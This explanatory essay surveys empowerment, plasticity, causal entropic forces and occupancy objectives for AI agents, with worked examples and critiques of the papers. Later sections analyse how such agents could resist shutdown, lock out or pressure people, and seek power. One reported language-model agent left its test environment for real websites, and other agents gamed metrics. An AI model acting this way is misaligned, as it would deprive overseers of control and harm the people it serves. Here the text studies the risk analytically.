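Suppose a panel has 20 lamps, each with its own reliable switch. An agent that can set all 20 switches in one action can produce 2²⁰ (about a million) outcomes, so it has 20 bits of empowerment. In another room, a lever determines whether a city floods. If the agent can observe the result, the lever gives it 1 bit of empowerment.

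An agent that had to choose between the rooms would choose the one with the lamps. With access to both, it would have 21 bits of empowerment, and it would rather lose control of the lever than of two lamps. It would have no reason to prevent a flood that left the panel and the lever working, since its empowerment would not change. If the flood would destroy the panel, the agent would have a reason to prevent it, but only to keep control of the lamps.

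As with the vaccine and the grains of sand, a count of bits does not measure how much the outcomes matter. Klyubin and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because it makes the measure independent of any task or of what the actions mean. It also means that useless abilities count toward empowerment. In their example, an animal that lives in complete darkness but can produce a flash of light would keep both the flash and its eyes under selection for empowerment, whether or not the flash was useful.

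An agent could gain more empowerment by tampering with what its sensors receive than from almost anything it could do in the outside world. If its camera faced a screen of a million black or white pixels, and it could set and see every pixel, it would have a million bits of empowerment.

### Changing the sensors, horizon or actions

In the grid experiment, the pushable box raised empowerment only when the agent could sense the box's position. When the agent could sense only its own position, empowerment was 5.93 bits in every cell, as if there were no box. An agent seeking high empowerment would have had a reason to approach the box only in the first case, although the world and the agent's available actions were the same in both.

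A small example can reverse a ranking completely. Suppose that an agent could start in a central cell with four dead-end cells around it, to the north, south, east and west, or at the south end of a long corridor that runs north. It can stay still or move one cell in any of the four directions. With a horizon of three steps, the central cell is better, but each of the other rows in this table changes one thing and makes the corridor better:

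| Conditions | Central cell (bits) | End of corridor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, all moves, full position sensor | 2.32 | 2.00 |
| 10 steps instead of 3 | 2.32 | 3.46 |
| Sensor reports only north–south position | 1.58 | 2.00 |
| Agent can move only north or south | 1.58 | 2.00 |

A horizon can be too long as well as too short. In the 100-cell maze, a horizon long enough to reach every cell from any other would give every cell the same score, log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits, so an agent would have no reason to prefer the centre. A short horizon misses options that are further away. In an example from Jung and colleagues, a taxi's empowerment rises near a waiting passenger because picking up the passenger opens new possibilities, but only if the taxi can reach the passenger within the horizon.

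The same formula for empowerment applies to any agent, which is why Klyubin and colleagues call it universal. But how it ranks states depends on the agent's sensors, actions and horizon. An animal's sensors and actions evolved, whereas designers choose those of an AI system, and that choice partly determines which situations the system will prefer.

### Plasticity, the reverse flow

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence its observations. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as the reverse, how much an agent's observations influence its actions. An agent has no plasticity if it always does the same thing or ignores what it observes.

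Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't separate an agent's influence on its environment from the environment's influence on the agent. Abel and colleagues instead use directed information. At each step, it measures how much information one sequence's history provides about the next item in another, beyond what the second sequence's own past provides, and it sums these amounts over all steps. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. If two people play poker and each one's actions are the other's observations, one player's influence equals the other's responsiveness.

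They also prove that there is a tradeoff between an agent's empowerment and its plasticity. Over the same period, the two add up to the mutual information between the agent's actions and observations, which is limited. For example, an agent with two possible actions and two possible observations can exchange at most 10 bits with its environment in 10 steps. If its empowerment is 10 bits, its plasticity must be zero, meaning its observations had no influence on its actions.

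Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. At the left end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss sets the lamp, so the mouse can respond to new information but has no control. At the right end, the mouse controls the lamp completely and learns nothing new from it. The rooms in between allow some control and some learning. Abel and colleagues suggest that designers should balance plasticity and empowerment, because an agent with too little plasticity can't adapt and one with too little empowerment can't control its environment. The limit applies only when both are measured over the same period, so an agent could also alternate between them.

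The empowerment in this result is that of an agent with a particular behaviour, so it is closer to effective empowerment than to Klyubin's original measure. The result therefore doesn't show that an agent must give up potential control in order to learn. Plasticity is also not the same as learning. Abel and colleagues note that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, because the agent's actions fully determine its observations. A program could read an encyclopedia and behave quite differently afterwards, yet have zero plasticity if the text was fixed and the program's actions determined everything it saw.

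Plasticity would also make a poor objective by itself. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) derives a method for maximising it and tests the method in small simulated worlds. In a world with two states, the agent ended up with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. Its empowerment was zero because it always chose the same action in a given situation, though it could have exerted control by acting differently. In a larger world, the agent could cross a bridge to a room where it could move freely or to one where every action took it to a random position. It headed for the random room, much as a curious agent is drawn to a noisy television.

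## How empowerment is estimated, and what the estimates reward

Researchers can calculate empowerment exactly for a robot on a small tiled floor, but not for one that sees through a camera. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm has to go through every action sequence and every possible state, and even a 20-by-20-pixel black-and-white image has 2⁴⁰⁰ (about 10¹²⁰) possible states. It also needs the probability of each outcome after each sequence, which an agent in an unfamiliar world doesn't know. In larger worlds, researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate mutual information from experience. An agent trained to raise this estimate can sometimes do so without gaining influence over anything important.

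### The decoder bound

The usual method trains a network called a decoder to guess which actions the agent took from the state it ended up in. If the guesses are better than chance, the actions must have influenced the state. With A for the actions and S for the later state, the reasoning takes three steps:

1. The mutual information is I(A;S) = H(A) − H(A|S), where the last term is the remaining uncertainty about the actions.
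2. The decoder gives the actions a probability q(a|s). Its average surprisal equals H(A|S) plus the average KL divergence of the true probabilities from the decoder's. That divergence is never negative, so the surprisal is at least H(A|S).
3. Putting the surprisal in place of H(A|S) gives a lower bound:

I(A;S) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(a|s)

The right-hand side is the score. Computing it requires only a record of actions and the states that followed, and it is lower than the true value by exactly the KL divergence in step 2.

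Suppose an agent presses one of four buttons at random, and each lights a different lamp. The mutual information between button and lamp is 2 bits, and a decoder that always identifies the button from the lamp with certainty scores 2. A decoder that assigns the right button a probability of 70% scores 1.49, and one that assigns every button 25% scores 0. One that assigns the right button only 1% scores −4.64, although mutual information can't be negative. The agent has the same influence in every case, so a low score may mean only that the decoder is poor.

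The agent can also raise its score by making its outcomes easier to decode. For example, it might be able to reach 16 places in a forest, which is worth 4 bits, but the places look so similar that the decoder's average surprisal is 3 bits, so the score is 1 bit. If the agent goes to one of four places marked with coloured flags, which the decoder always recognises, it scores 2 bits. Training would favour the flags, although the agent's real influence would be halved from 4 bits to 2.

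Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, applied this bound to empowerment and computed it directly from images. In rooms with at most 400 states, they compared these estimates with the exact values. Both were highest in the same places, such as the centre of a large room and the area near the doors between two rooms. In the two-room world, the correlation was 1.00 but R², another measure of fit, was 0.90. The estimates probably had the right pattern, which is what matters for choosing actions, but not quite the right size.

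Further experiments used worlds too large for the exact calculation, with a horizon of five steps. The agent built a wall to hold back flowing lava, and in another test it learned to escape a predator. In a world with a locked door, estimated empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door. These results are encouraging, but the agent's behaviour was the only check on the estimates.

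### Learning skills without a reward

Researchers next used the bound to teach agents skills. A skill is a way of behaving that the agent selects by a code, z. Unlike a fixed sequence of actions, a skill can respond to what happens along the way. In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), Karol Gregor and colleagues trained skills so that a decoder could identify each one from the state where it ended. They aimed to maximise the number of different states the agent could reliably reach.

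*Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) points out that fixing the number of skills in advance caps the empowerment an agent can reach, so 16 skills can never give more than 4 bits. The reward also discourages exploration because, as *Intrinsically motivated option learning* (2022) explains, the decoder hasn't yet learned to connect a new state with the skill that reached it. With 16 equally likely skills, a familiar state earns 3.85 bits if the decoder gives the right skill a 90% probability, while a new state earns nothing if the decoder can only guess.

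In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) had simulated robots learn skills that were distinguishable in every state the robots visited, not only the last. The robots learned to walk and jump. In several standard tests, one of the skills solved the task even though the agent had never received the task's reward. The approach therefore looked like a general way to prepare an agent for tasks not yet specified.

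### Small distinguishable movements

Mutual information depends on whether outcomes are distinguishable, not on how different they are. A robot that can hold its leg at any of 16 slightly different angles has 4 bits of influence by this measure, the same as a robot that can walk to any of 16 towns, even though holding the angles is much easier to learn.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that this happens in practice. When they trained a simulated four-legged robot with the method of Eysenbach and colleagues, it learned to strike various poses in place. On this robot and a simulated two-legged runner, the skills learned with that method and a related one ended closer to the starting state than random actions did. In a hurdle-jumping task, the skills became less useful with more training. Their explanation is that static, predictable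 movements are easier to decode.

A perfect decoder would not solve this problem, because the true mutual information is also the same for the angles and the towns. Adding noise, as Jung and colleagues did with their pendulum, would hide the smallest differences, but a designer would have to decide how much to add. Another common remedy was to give the decoder only the robot's horizontal position. The robot then had to travel to get a high score, but only because the designer had decided that travelling mattered.

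Park and colleagues replaced mutual information with a reward for distance. A network φ gives each state a position on a map, and each skill z is a direction on that map. The agent maximises

(φ(final state) − φ(first state)) · z

on condition that no two states are further apart on the map than they are in reality. The agent can therefore cover a large distance on the map only by changing its actual state a great deal. The four-legged robot learned to travel far in almost every direction, without any special treatment of its position. In a version with 16 separate skills, it learned five ways of moving around, six rotations, three poses and two flips.

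This method requires a meaningful distance between states. Park and colleagues note that camera images may not provide one, since, for instance, a small change in lighting can alter every pixel. *METRA* (2023) instead used temporal distance, the number of steps needed to get from one state to another. According to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), this let agents learn to move around from images alone.

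### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about whether METRA is an alternative to mutual information. *Efficient Skill Discovery via Regret-Aware Optimization* (2025) describes it as measuring the dependence between skills and final states with a Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far apart outcomes are. *Can a MISL Fly?* (Zheng et al., 2024) analyses it as a form of mutual-information skill learning. Part of METRA's success may therefore come from how it learns its representation of states rather than from abandoning mutual information.

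Rewarding distance also has drawbacks. A robot that walks in a circle ends where it began, so it covers no distance on the map. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) reports that METRA's reward fell to zero for repetitive movements. Its method therefore builds on the mutual-information objective, despite the known problem with small differences. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025) found that METRA strongly favours the shortest cycle of movement. Simply adding METRA's reward to a reward for movements of different periods made every skill collapse into the same short cycle. The combination worked once each part of the system received information about the other's goal.

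Some recent work gives the designer more control over what counts as a skill. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes a method by Hu and colleagues that maximises the mutual information between a skill and chosen variables while minimising it for all the others. A robot might learn to move a cup without disturbing anything else on the table. The paper's own method has the same aim and also works with distance-based methods. Limiting side effects like this seems useful for safety, but somebody has to choose the variables. The Atari system in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* has no separate stage of learning without rewards, and the choices it makes while pursuing a task shape the skills it learns.

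### How much data a large value needs

Even if high mutual information were exactly what a designer wanted, it would be hard to verify. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any procedure that computes a lower bound from N samples and is right at least 99% of the time, whatever the underlying distribution. They proved that if N is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96% the procedure's answer is no more than

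2 ln N + 5 nats

This limit is about 27 bits for a thousand samples and 47 bits for a million. Certifying 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion samples, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that this many would be enough.

The proof relies on the same fact as the birthday paradox. Suppose a panel has 100 lamps, each with its own switch, which gives it 100 bits of empowerment. A tester tries 1,000 random settings and sees 1,000 different patterns. But a panel that could show only 100 million patterns, which is less than 27 bits, would also produce 1,000 different patterns about 99.5% of the time. A procedure that must not overestimate empowerment for either panel therefore can't report 100 bits for either.

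The theorem applies only to procedures that make no assumptions about the distribution. If the tester knew that each switch affected only its own lamp, the same 1,000 trials would be enough to certify most of the 100 bits. McAllester and Stratos also propose estimating mutual information by subtracting one estimated entropy from another. This can give realistic values when mutual information is large, but it doesn't guarantee that the true value is at least that high. A claim that an agent has very high empowerment must therefore rest on assumptions about its world as well as on data. A lower bound also can't confirm that an AI has little influence, because the true value may be higher than the bound.

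### Empowerment of language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, used empowerment to evaluate agents instead of training them. They wanted a measure of general ability that doesn't require people to write tasks and mark the results. Their method estimates effective empowerment from records of what an agent read and did:

1. Take an observation, the agent's next action, and an observation from a random number of steps later.
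2. Use a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that two descriptions of the same situation get similar numbers.
3. Train one network to pick the true later observation out of a batch, given only the current observation, and train another to do the same given the action too.
4. Subtract the first network's score from the second's and average the results.

The difference between the two networks' scores estimates how much knowing the action helps to predict what happens later. Each network is trained on a lower bound, but the difference is not a lower bound, so the estimate can be too high, too low or even negative.

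Song and colleagues first tested the method on two text-based games where they could calculate empowerment directly, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct values. When they reworded the observations, counting states failed because it treated each wording as a new state. Their method still worked well on the grid, but its accuracy on the puzzle is less clear because the main text reports a small error, while an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits where the true value was 0.295.

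Removing the instruction to reason before acting lowered effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. In both games, agents with higher effective empowerment tended to earn more reward. There is a theoretical reason to expect this, because effective empowerment sets a minimum for average reward if rewards are spread uniformly over the possible states and some further assumptions hold. But the tasks people give to agents are not spread uniformly over those states.

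Song and colleagues next compared four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of simulated websites where agents carry out tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. In three of the four kinds of website, empowerment and reward had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, though each figure is based on only four models. Across all 16 combinations of model and website, the correlation was 0.39. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited, had correlations with reward of at most 0.16.

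The result also depends on how one measures performance. The reward is discounted, so a success counts for less if it takes more steps. These are the figures for three of the models on the simulated version of Reddit:

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.2 | 0.054 | 0.71 |
| o3 | 17.1 | 0.032 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7 | 0.015 | 0.42 |

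The model that completed the most tasks had the lowest estimated empowerment. The fourth model, from the Qwen family, had a fairly high estimate but performed poorly. In 43 of its 106 attempts, it left the simulation for outside websites, often the real Reddit, where it could reach many new pages but could not complete its task.

In a test of customer-service agents with software tools, empowerment and reward ranked three sizes of Qwen model in the same order on airline tasks. On retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3–7% of the time, the two rankings were opposite. The smaller models made up invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and the estimator counted that variety as influence. Like the robot that changed the angle of its leg, these agents produced outcomes that were distinguishable but useless.

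Song and colleagues also suggest using empowerment to monitor agents for actions that give them more access or control. They removed the automatic login from one of the WebArena sites, so agents had to find a username and password. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. The average empowerment estimate was 0.27 bits for typing valid login details and −0.09 bits for typing invalid ones. The estimator detected an important step without anyone labelling it. However, the task required the agent to log in, so the experiment doesn't show that empowerment can distinguish authorised from unauthorised access. Song and colleagues note that their measure misses indirect influence, such as changing what other agents believe.

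The estimates could usefully supplement ordinary tests because people can check the odd cases, as Song and colleagues did with the agent that left the simulation. The researchers propose training agents on the measure in future work, but warn that optimising for empowerment can encourage agents to game the metric or explore unsafely. An agent trained this way would have an incentive to produce varied error messages or leave its test environment whenever that raised its score.

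## Path entropy and empowerment pursued by an AI for itself

An AI agent that gets out of its test environment can usually reach more places than before. An agent rewarded for keeping its own options open therefore has a reason to get out, and to get past other limits, including those that people set. Empowerment gives an agent this reason, and so do causal path entropy, one of the candidates on Tegmark's list, and the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards an agent for actually taking varied paths.

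### Causal entropic forces

A stretched rubber band pulls back largely because its molecules have more tangled arrangements than straight ones. Physicists call this an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a version that counts possible futures instead of present arrangements. For a system in state x, they define the causal path entropy as

S(x, τ) = −k Σ Pr(path | x) ln Pr(path | x)

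The sum (strictly an integral) runs over all the paths the system could take during a time τ, the time horizon. The force is

F = T ∇S

The force pushes the system in the direction that increases path entropy fastest, and T sets its strength. If one position leads to 8 equally likely paths and its neighbour leads to 16, their entropies are 2.08k and 2.77k, so the force points towards the neighbour. There is no force if τ is zero, if the surroundings are the same everywhere, or if the system is deterministic and so has only one path.

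Wissner-Gross and Freer simulated four systems, in which random thermal pushes made the future uncertain:

- A particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls.
- A cart with a hanging pole swung the pole up and kept it upright, although the force acted only on the cart.
- In a puzzle modelled on tests of tool use in chimpanzees and crows, a large disc could not fit into a tube that held a small one. It knocked another small disc into the tube, which released the one inside.
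- In a cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments lined up and pulled both ends of a string together, which brought a third disc within reach.

These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong enough to overcome the system's own dynamics and the horizon τ was long enough. For the cart, τ had to exceed the time the pole takes to swing through half a circle.

Causal path entropy resembles empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues had already used to balance a pole in 2008. But path entropy also includes variety that the system can't control. For example, the button that sends an agent to one of 1,000 random rooms provides almost 10 bits of path entropy but no empowerment.

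### Kappen's objection

Kappen's *Comment* (2013) argued that the formula cannot explain the simulations. In discrete time, the entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty added at each step. If the random pushes have the same strength everywhere, each step adds the same amount, so the path entropy is the same from every starting state and the force is zero.

A walker that tosses a coin every second and steps left or right can take 2¹⁰ equally likely paths in ten seconds, which gives 10 bits of path entropy. In a cupboard two cells wide, where a step into the wall leaves the walker in place, the path entropy is still 10 bits because each toss still leads to one of two different cells. Path entropy doesn't measure the uncertainty about where the walker ends up, which is about 2.7 bits in the open and 1 bit in the cupboard. Similarly, a small push can make an upright pole fall either way,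 but path entropy counts only the push, not how much its effects grow.

Kappen allowed that the entropy could depend on position in some cases, such as when the walls absorbed particles, but he argued that the elastic collisions Wissner-Gross and Freer described would not have this effect. The published derivation is less clear, because it gives zero probability to any path that leaves an allowed region. If the program discarded such paths, a particle near a wall would have fewer possible paths and the force would be real, but it would come entirely from the boundaries the researchers had drawn.

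In continuous time, the path entropy is infinite. Kappen suggested replacing it with the entropy relative to a reference motion. That entropy does depend on the starting state and might produce the reported force, but Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify a reference motion. Kappen also thought that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation results, but not those for the particle or the pole. He disputes only whether the stated entropy produced the simulated behaviour. His objection doesn't apply to empowerment, which depends on the outcomes the agent can choose between. If the walker could choose its steps, its ten-step empowerment would be 3.46 bits in the open and 1 bit in the cupboard.

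### The claim of generality

According to Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013), a single equation based on physics could describe intelligence and lead to new insights in finance and robotics. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis disputed such claims in The New Yorker. They called the physics made up, because real particles don't look ahead and steer towards varied futures. They also argued that a few hand-picked toy problems did not show that the method was general, and that programmers would have no reliable way to get the behaviour they wanted.

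The science writer Philip Ball defended the physics in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013), pointing out that physicists often study invented laws to find out which features of a phenomenon are essential. He quoted Davis's reply that he and Marcus look for explanatory or computational power and "care very little about parsimony". Ball found the paper interesting and sober, but came to share some of Davis and Marcus's scepticism after watching a promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up. According to the video, Entropica's software could earn money trading stocks without being told to. Ball asked whether it had made real money or only done reasonably well in a simulation.

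The complaint about the programmer's intentions matters most for an AI objective, and it would still apply if Kappen were wrong. The force does not include freeing the disc from the tube as a goal. Wissner-Gross and Freer designed a puzzle in which freeing the disc made more motion possible, and they interpreted the result as tool use. A programmer who wanted the disc to stay in the tube would have to change the puzzle or add another objective.

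### The maximum occupancy principle

People usually assume that animals move in order to get food. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the reverse, that animals get food in order to keep moving. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes their maximum occupancy principle as inverting the traditional picture in which curiosity evolved to serve reward. An agent that follows the principle receives, at each step,

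r = −α log π(a|s) − β log p(s′|s,a)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The weight α is positive, and β is zero or more. Both terms are surprisals, so this reward is nearly the opposite of the one in SMiRL. The agent can't keep getting a high reward by repeating one unusual action, because the action would stop being unusual. Its average reward is the entropy of its actions, weighted by α, plus the entropy of their results, weighted by β. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1.

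Suppose α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9. A room that always offers four actions is worth 2 bits per step, or 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 bits in total. A room with two actions is worth 10 bits, and death is worth nothing because a dead agent has no choices. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues derive the best policy, under which the odds of choosing one room over another are 2^(γΔ), where Δ is the difference in their values. The agent therefore prefers the larger room over the smaller one by 512 to 1, and over death by 262,144 to 1, even though it has no explicit instruction to survive.

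Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested such an agent in a simulated arena with four rooms, each with food in one corner. Moving used energy. The agent explored all four rooms when it had energy to spare and went straight to food when it ran low. An agent rewarded for eating spent most of its time near one food source, and one that moved at random died early. In another version, every action in one room led to a random neighbouring position. Agents with β above zero could be drawn to this room, much as curious agents are drawn to a noisy television. Depending on γ, they could also avoid it, because a random room makes food harder to find, which reduces later variety.

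Empowerment depends on the choices an agent has, whereas occupancy depends on the choices it makes. An empowerment agent that finds the best position can stay there without using any of its options. For this reason, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that empowerment tends to produce predictable behaviour. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, compared the objectives on a 5-by-5 grid with food sources in opposite corners. An agent could tell whether a source had food only by standing on it. Occupancy agents moved back and forth between the sources, while empowerment agents mostly stayed around one, where they had more control over what they would observe. (Agents based on active inference, a related design, behaved similarly to the empowerment agents.)

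Occupancy with β = 0 also doesn't require actions to have any effect. A panel of 20 switches connected to nothing is worth 20 bits per step to an agent with this objective, the same as the panel with 20 lamps, but it provides no empowerment.

### People who might restrict the agent

The agents in these simulations could do little harm. A more capable agent with the same objective would have to deal with people who could confine it, overrule it or switch it off.

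Being switched off is like death for an occupancy agent. With γ = 0.9, a 1% chance at each step of being switched off would reduce the expected total for the agent with four actions from 20 bits to about 18.3. With γ = 0.999, the total would fall from 2,000 bits to 182. A patient agent would therefore give up a great deal of variety in the short term to remove even a small risk of shutdown. Keeping it busy with harmless choices would make this worse, because the panel of disconnected switches would give it ten times as much to lose as four actions do.

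Limiting empowerment to a short horizon gives some protection against an agent resisting shutdown, since an agent that looks only five steps ahead has no reason to prevent a shutdown on the sixth. But such an agent would also lack most of what makes a capable system useful, so designers would be under pressure to lengthen the horizon.

People can also reduce an agent's empowerment without switching it off. A person who reverses the agent's switch 10% of the time removes almost half of its control, just as an unreliable switch would, and the agent can regain that control by locking the person out. A person who reliably carries out the agent's requests gives it more control, much as the pushable box did in Klyubin's grid. An agent with this objective therefore does better with obedient people than with independent ones, whether it persuades them or threatens them.

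The cooperation puzzle is only weak evidence that such an AI would cooperate with people, because the two discs needed each other. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag forces so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone. An AI that depended on people for electricity and repairs would have a similar reason to cooperate, and it might also avoid conflict because it could lose, but both reasons would weaken as it became more capable. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that agents driven by such forces might compete to "consume future histories", as living things compete for resources.

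Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report a basic form of altruism between a simulated agent and its pet. If β is above zero and the state includes other creatures' positions, an agent could gain from letting them move around unpredictably. This is a weak reason to value people's freedom, since a machine that moved objects at random could provide the same entropy.

### Options as a means

An agent doesn't need an objective about options to want them, because, as Yudkowsky argued, resources and survival help with almost any goal. Turner and colleagues formalised a similar idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They defined the POWER of a state s as

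POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the largest discounted total reward an agent could get from s onwards under a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets it whatever it does next, and the factor in front converts the total into an average per step. The formula also averages over a distribution of reward functions, which represents the goals the agent might have.

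Suppose an agent can switch itself off for good or enter a hall with doors to three rooms, each of which it could never leave. The reward for each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The off state has a POWER of 0.5, the average of one such number. The hall has a POWER of 0.75, the average of the largest of three. If the agent is patient enough to care almost entirely about where it ends up, entering the hall is best under three-quarters of the reward functions, because each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward.

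The theorems extend this reasoning to cases where the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, meaning a set with the same structure once the states are relabelled. For most distributions of reward functions, the action that leads to the larger set then leads to at least as much POWER as the other. Under further conditions, it is also at least as likely to be optimal. "Most" here means that if one starts from any distribution and swaps the rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting distributions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Another theorem implies that agents that care only about their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any one particular state, such as being switched off.

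These results assume a finite, fully observable environment and an exactly optimal policy. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are only partially observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal, and they don't claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. The results also depend on how the theorems count goals. If a designer gives a reward of 1 for switching off and 0 for each room, the best action is to switch off. Swapping the rewards gives three other versions in which the best action is to enter the hall, but the designer didn't choose a version at random. The theorems don't establish whether training produces goals that resemble a random choice.

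An agent that wants options as a means will give them up at some point. It enters the room with the highest reward and the door closes behind it. An agent that wants options for their own sake would stay in the hall if it could. They also value additional options differently. Suppose that an agent can set a panel of lamps once and for all, and each pattern has an independent random reward between 0 and 1:

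| Lamps | POWER | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.970 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.999999 | 20 |

The twenty-first lamp adds a full bit of empowerment, as much as the first did, but less than a millionth to the agent's POWER, so an agent with an ordinary goal would hardly fight over it. The contrast is smaller for goals that more resources always serve better, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If a designer makes empowerment itself the objective, the agent seeks control whatever else people want from it. Predicting this doesn't require an argument about what most goals have in common.

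### The claim about universal AI

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that the two kinds of power-seeking are connected. They study Self-AIXI, a variant of Hutter's AIXI that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan, and claim that as it learns to act optimally, it also maximises empowerment. If this were right, an ideal reward-seeking agent would have an intrinsic drive for control even if its designers hadn't given it that goal.

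Their argument uses the decoder bound on mutual information, which falls short of the true value by the KL divergence between the decoder's guesses and the true probabilities. They replace that divergence with one between two policies:

variational empowerment = I(A;S) − D(π*‖ζ)

Here π* is the optimal policy and ζ is the agent's prediction of its own actions. In the paper, the divergence is averaged over histories and summed over steps. As the agent learns, ζ approaches π* and the divergence falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that variational empowerment has then reached its maximum.

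The substitution is not justified. The true probability in the original bound is a posterior, the probability that the agent took an action given what happened afterwards, whereas a policy gives the probability of the action given only what happened before. Suppose an agent turns a lamp on or off with equal probability. Once the lamp is lit, the posterior probability that the agent chose "on" is 1, so the mutual information is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit. Using the policy instead of the posterior gives log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0.

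Hayashi and Takahashi justify the substitution by noting that the most likely action under a certain kind of policy also has the highest expected reward. This is true, but it concerns how the agent chooses actions and doesn't help anyone infer an action from its effects. For longer sequences, the substituted formula can be above zero because later actions may depend on earlier observations. It then measures how much the observations influence the actions, which Abel and colleagues call plasticity, the reverse of empowerment.

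The conclusion would not follow even if the substitution were correct, because the mutual information can still be small when the divergence is zero and the bound is exact. For example, an agent that always turns the lamp on because this earns the most reward soon learns to predict its own action perfectly. The divergence is then zero, but so is the mutual information, as it was for the person who always left the light on.

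Hayashi and Takahashi first define AIXI's policy as choosing the single action with the highest expected reward. That choice has no entropy, so the mutual information between the action and its result is zero. They later use a softmax policy, which gives better actions a higher probability but still gives the others some chance. That policy has some entropy, but it doesn't generally choose actions with the probabilities that maximise mutual information.

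One could instead read I(A;S) as true empowerment, with the maximisation over behaviour already included, as in some of the paper's equations. The bound would then apply to the empowerment of the agent's current state. But power-seeking means moving to states with higher empowerment, and better prediction of the agent's own actions gives it no reason to move. The general claim also fails if an environment gives a large reward for entering a state that the agent can never leave or affect. An optimal agent that knows this will enter the state and have no empowerment from then on.

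Part of Hayashi and Takahashi's argument still holds. They imagine an agent choosing between a region with many possible actions and one with few, when both give the same short-term reward. An agent with an explicit bonus for empowerment would choose the region where it has more control. They warn that this could lead even an AI scientist motivated only by curiosity to manipulate or exploit people. They also suggest reducing the weight of the bonus over time so that the external reward eventually dominates. Until then, the agent would give up some reward for control.

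## Human empowerment as an AI's objective

An AI that maximises its own empowerment has a reason to take control away from people. A designer could instead have it maximise the empowerment of the person it works for. The AI might still gather resources, but only to widen that person's options. This objective is attractive because the AI could be useful without knowing what the person wants, much as someone who clears a blocked corridor helps everyone who needs to pass, wherever they are going.

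### Three channels in place of Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders, and must protect themselves, and each law gives way to the ones before it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argue that real robots can't apply rules like these, since even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm. An emergency off switch isn't enough either, because a robot may be doing something vital when it stops. They propose three quantities instead, each the capacity of a different channel:

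- Human empowerment runs from the person's actions to the person's own senses. A robot that keeps it high roughly follows the first law, since a dead person has no empowerment.
- Human-to-robot transfer empowerment runs from the person's actions to the robot's sensors. It is high if the robot stays where the person can influence it and responds predictably, which resembles the second law.
- Robot empowerment runs from the robot's actions to its own sensors, and gives it a reason to protect itself, as in the third law.

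In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser beam blocks a person's path but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam so the person can pass, and low when the robot stands right next to the person and gets in the way. Blocking the beam matters only when the person is close enough to cross it. The robot therefore needs no rule about lasers and no information about where the person wants to go. Salge and Polani also describe a computer-controlled companion in a dungeon game that acted on a weighted sum of similar quantities. It first got itself out of danger, because the player had more health left, and then killed two enemies.

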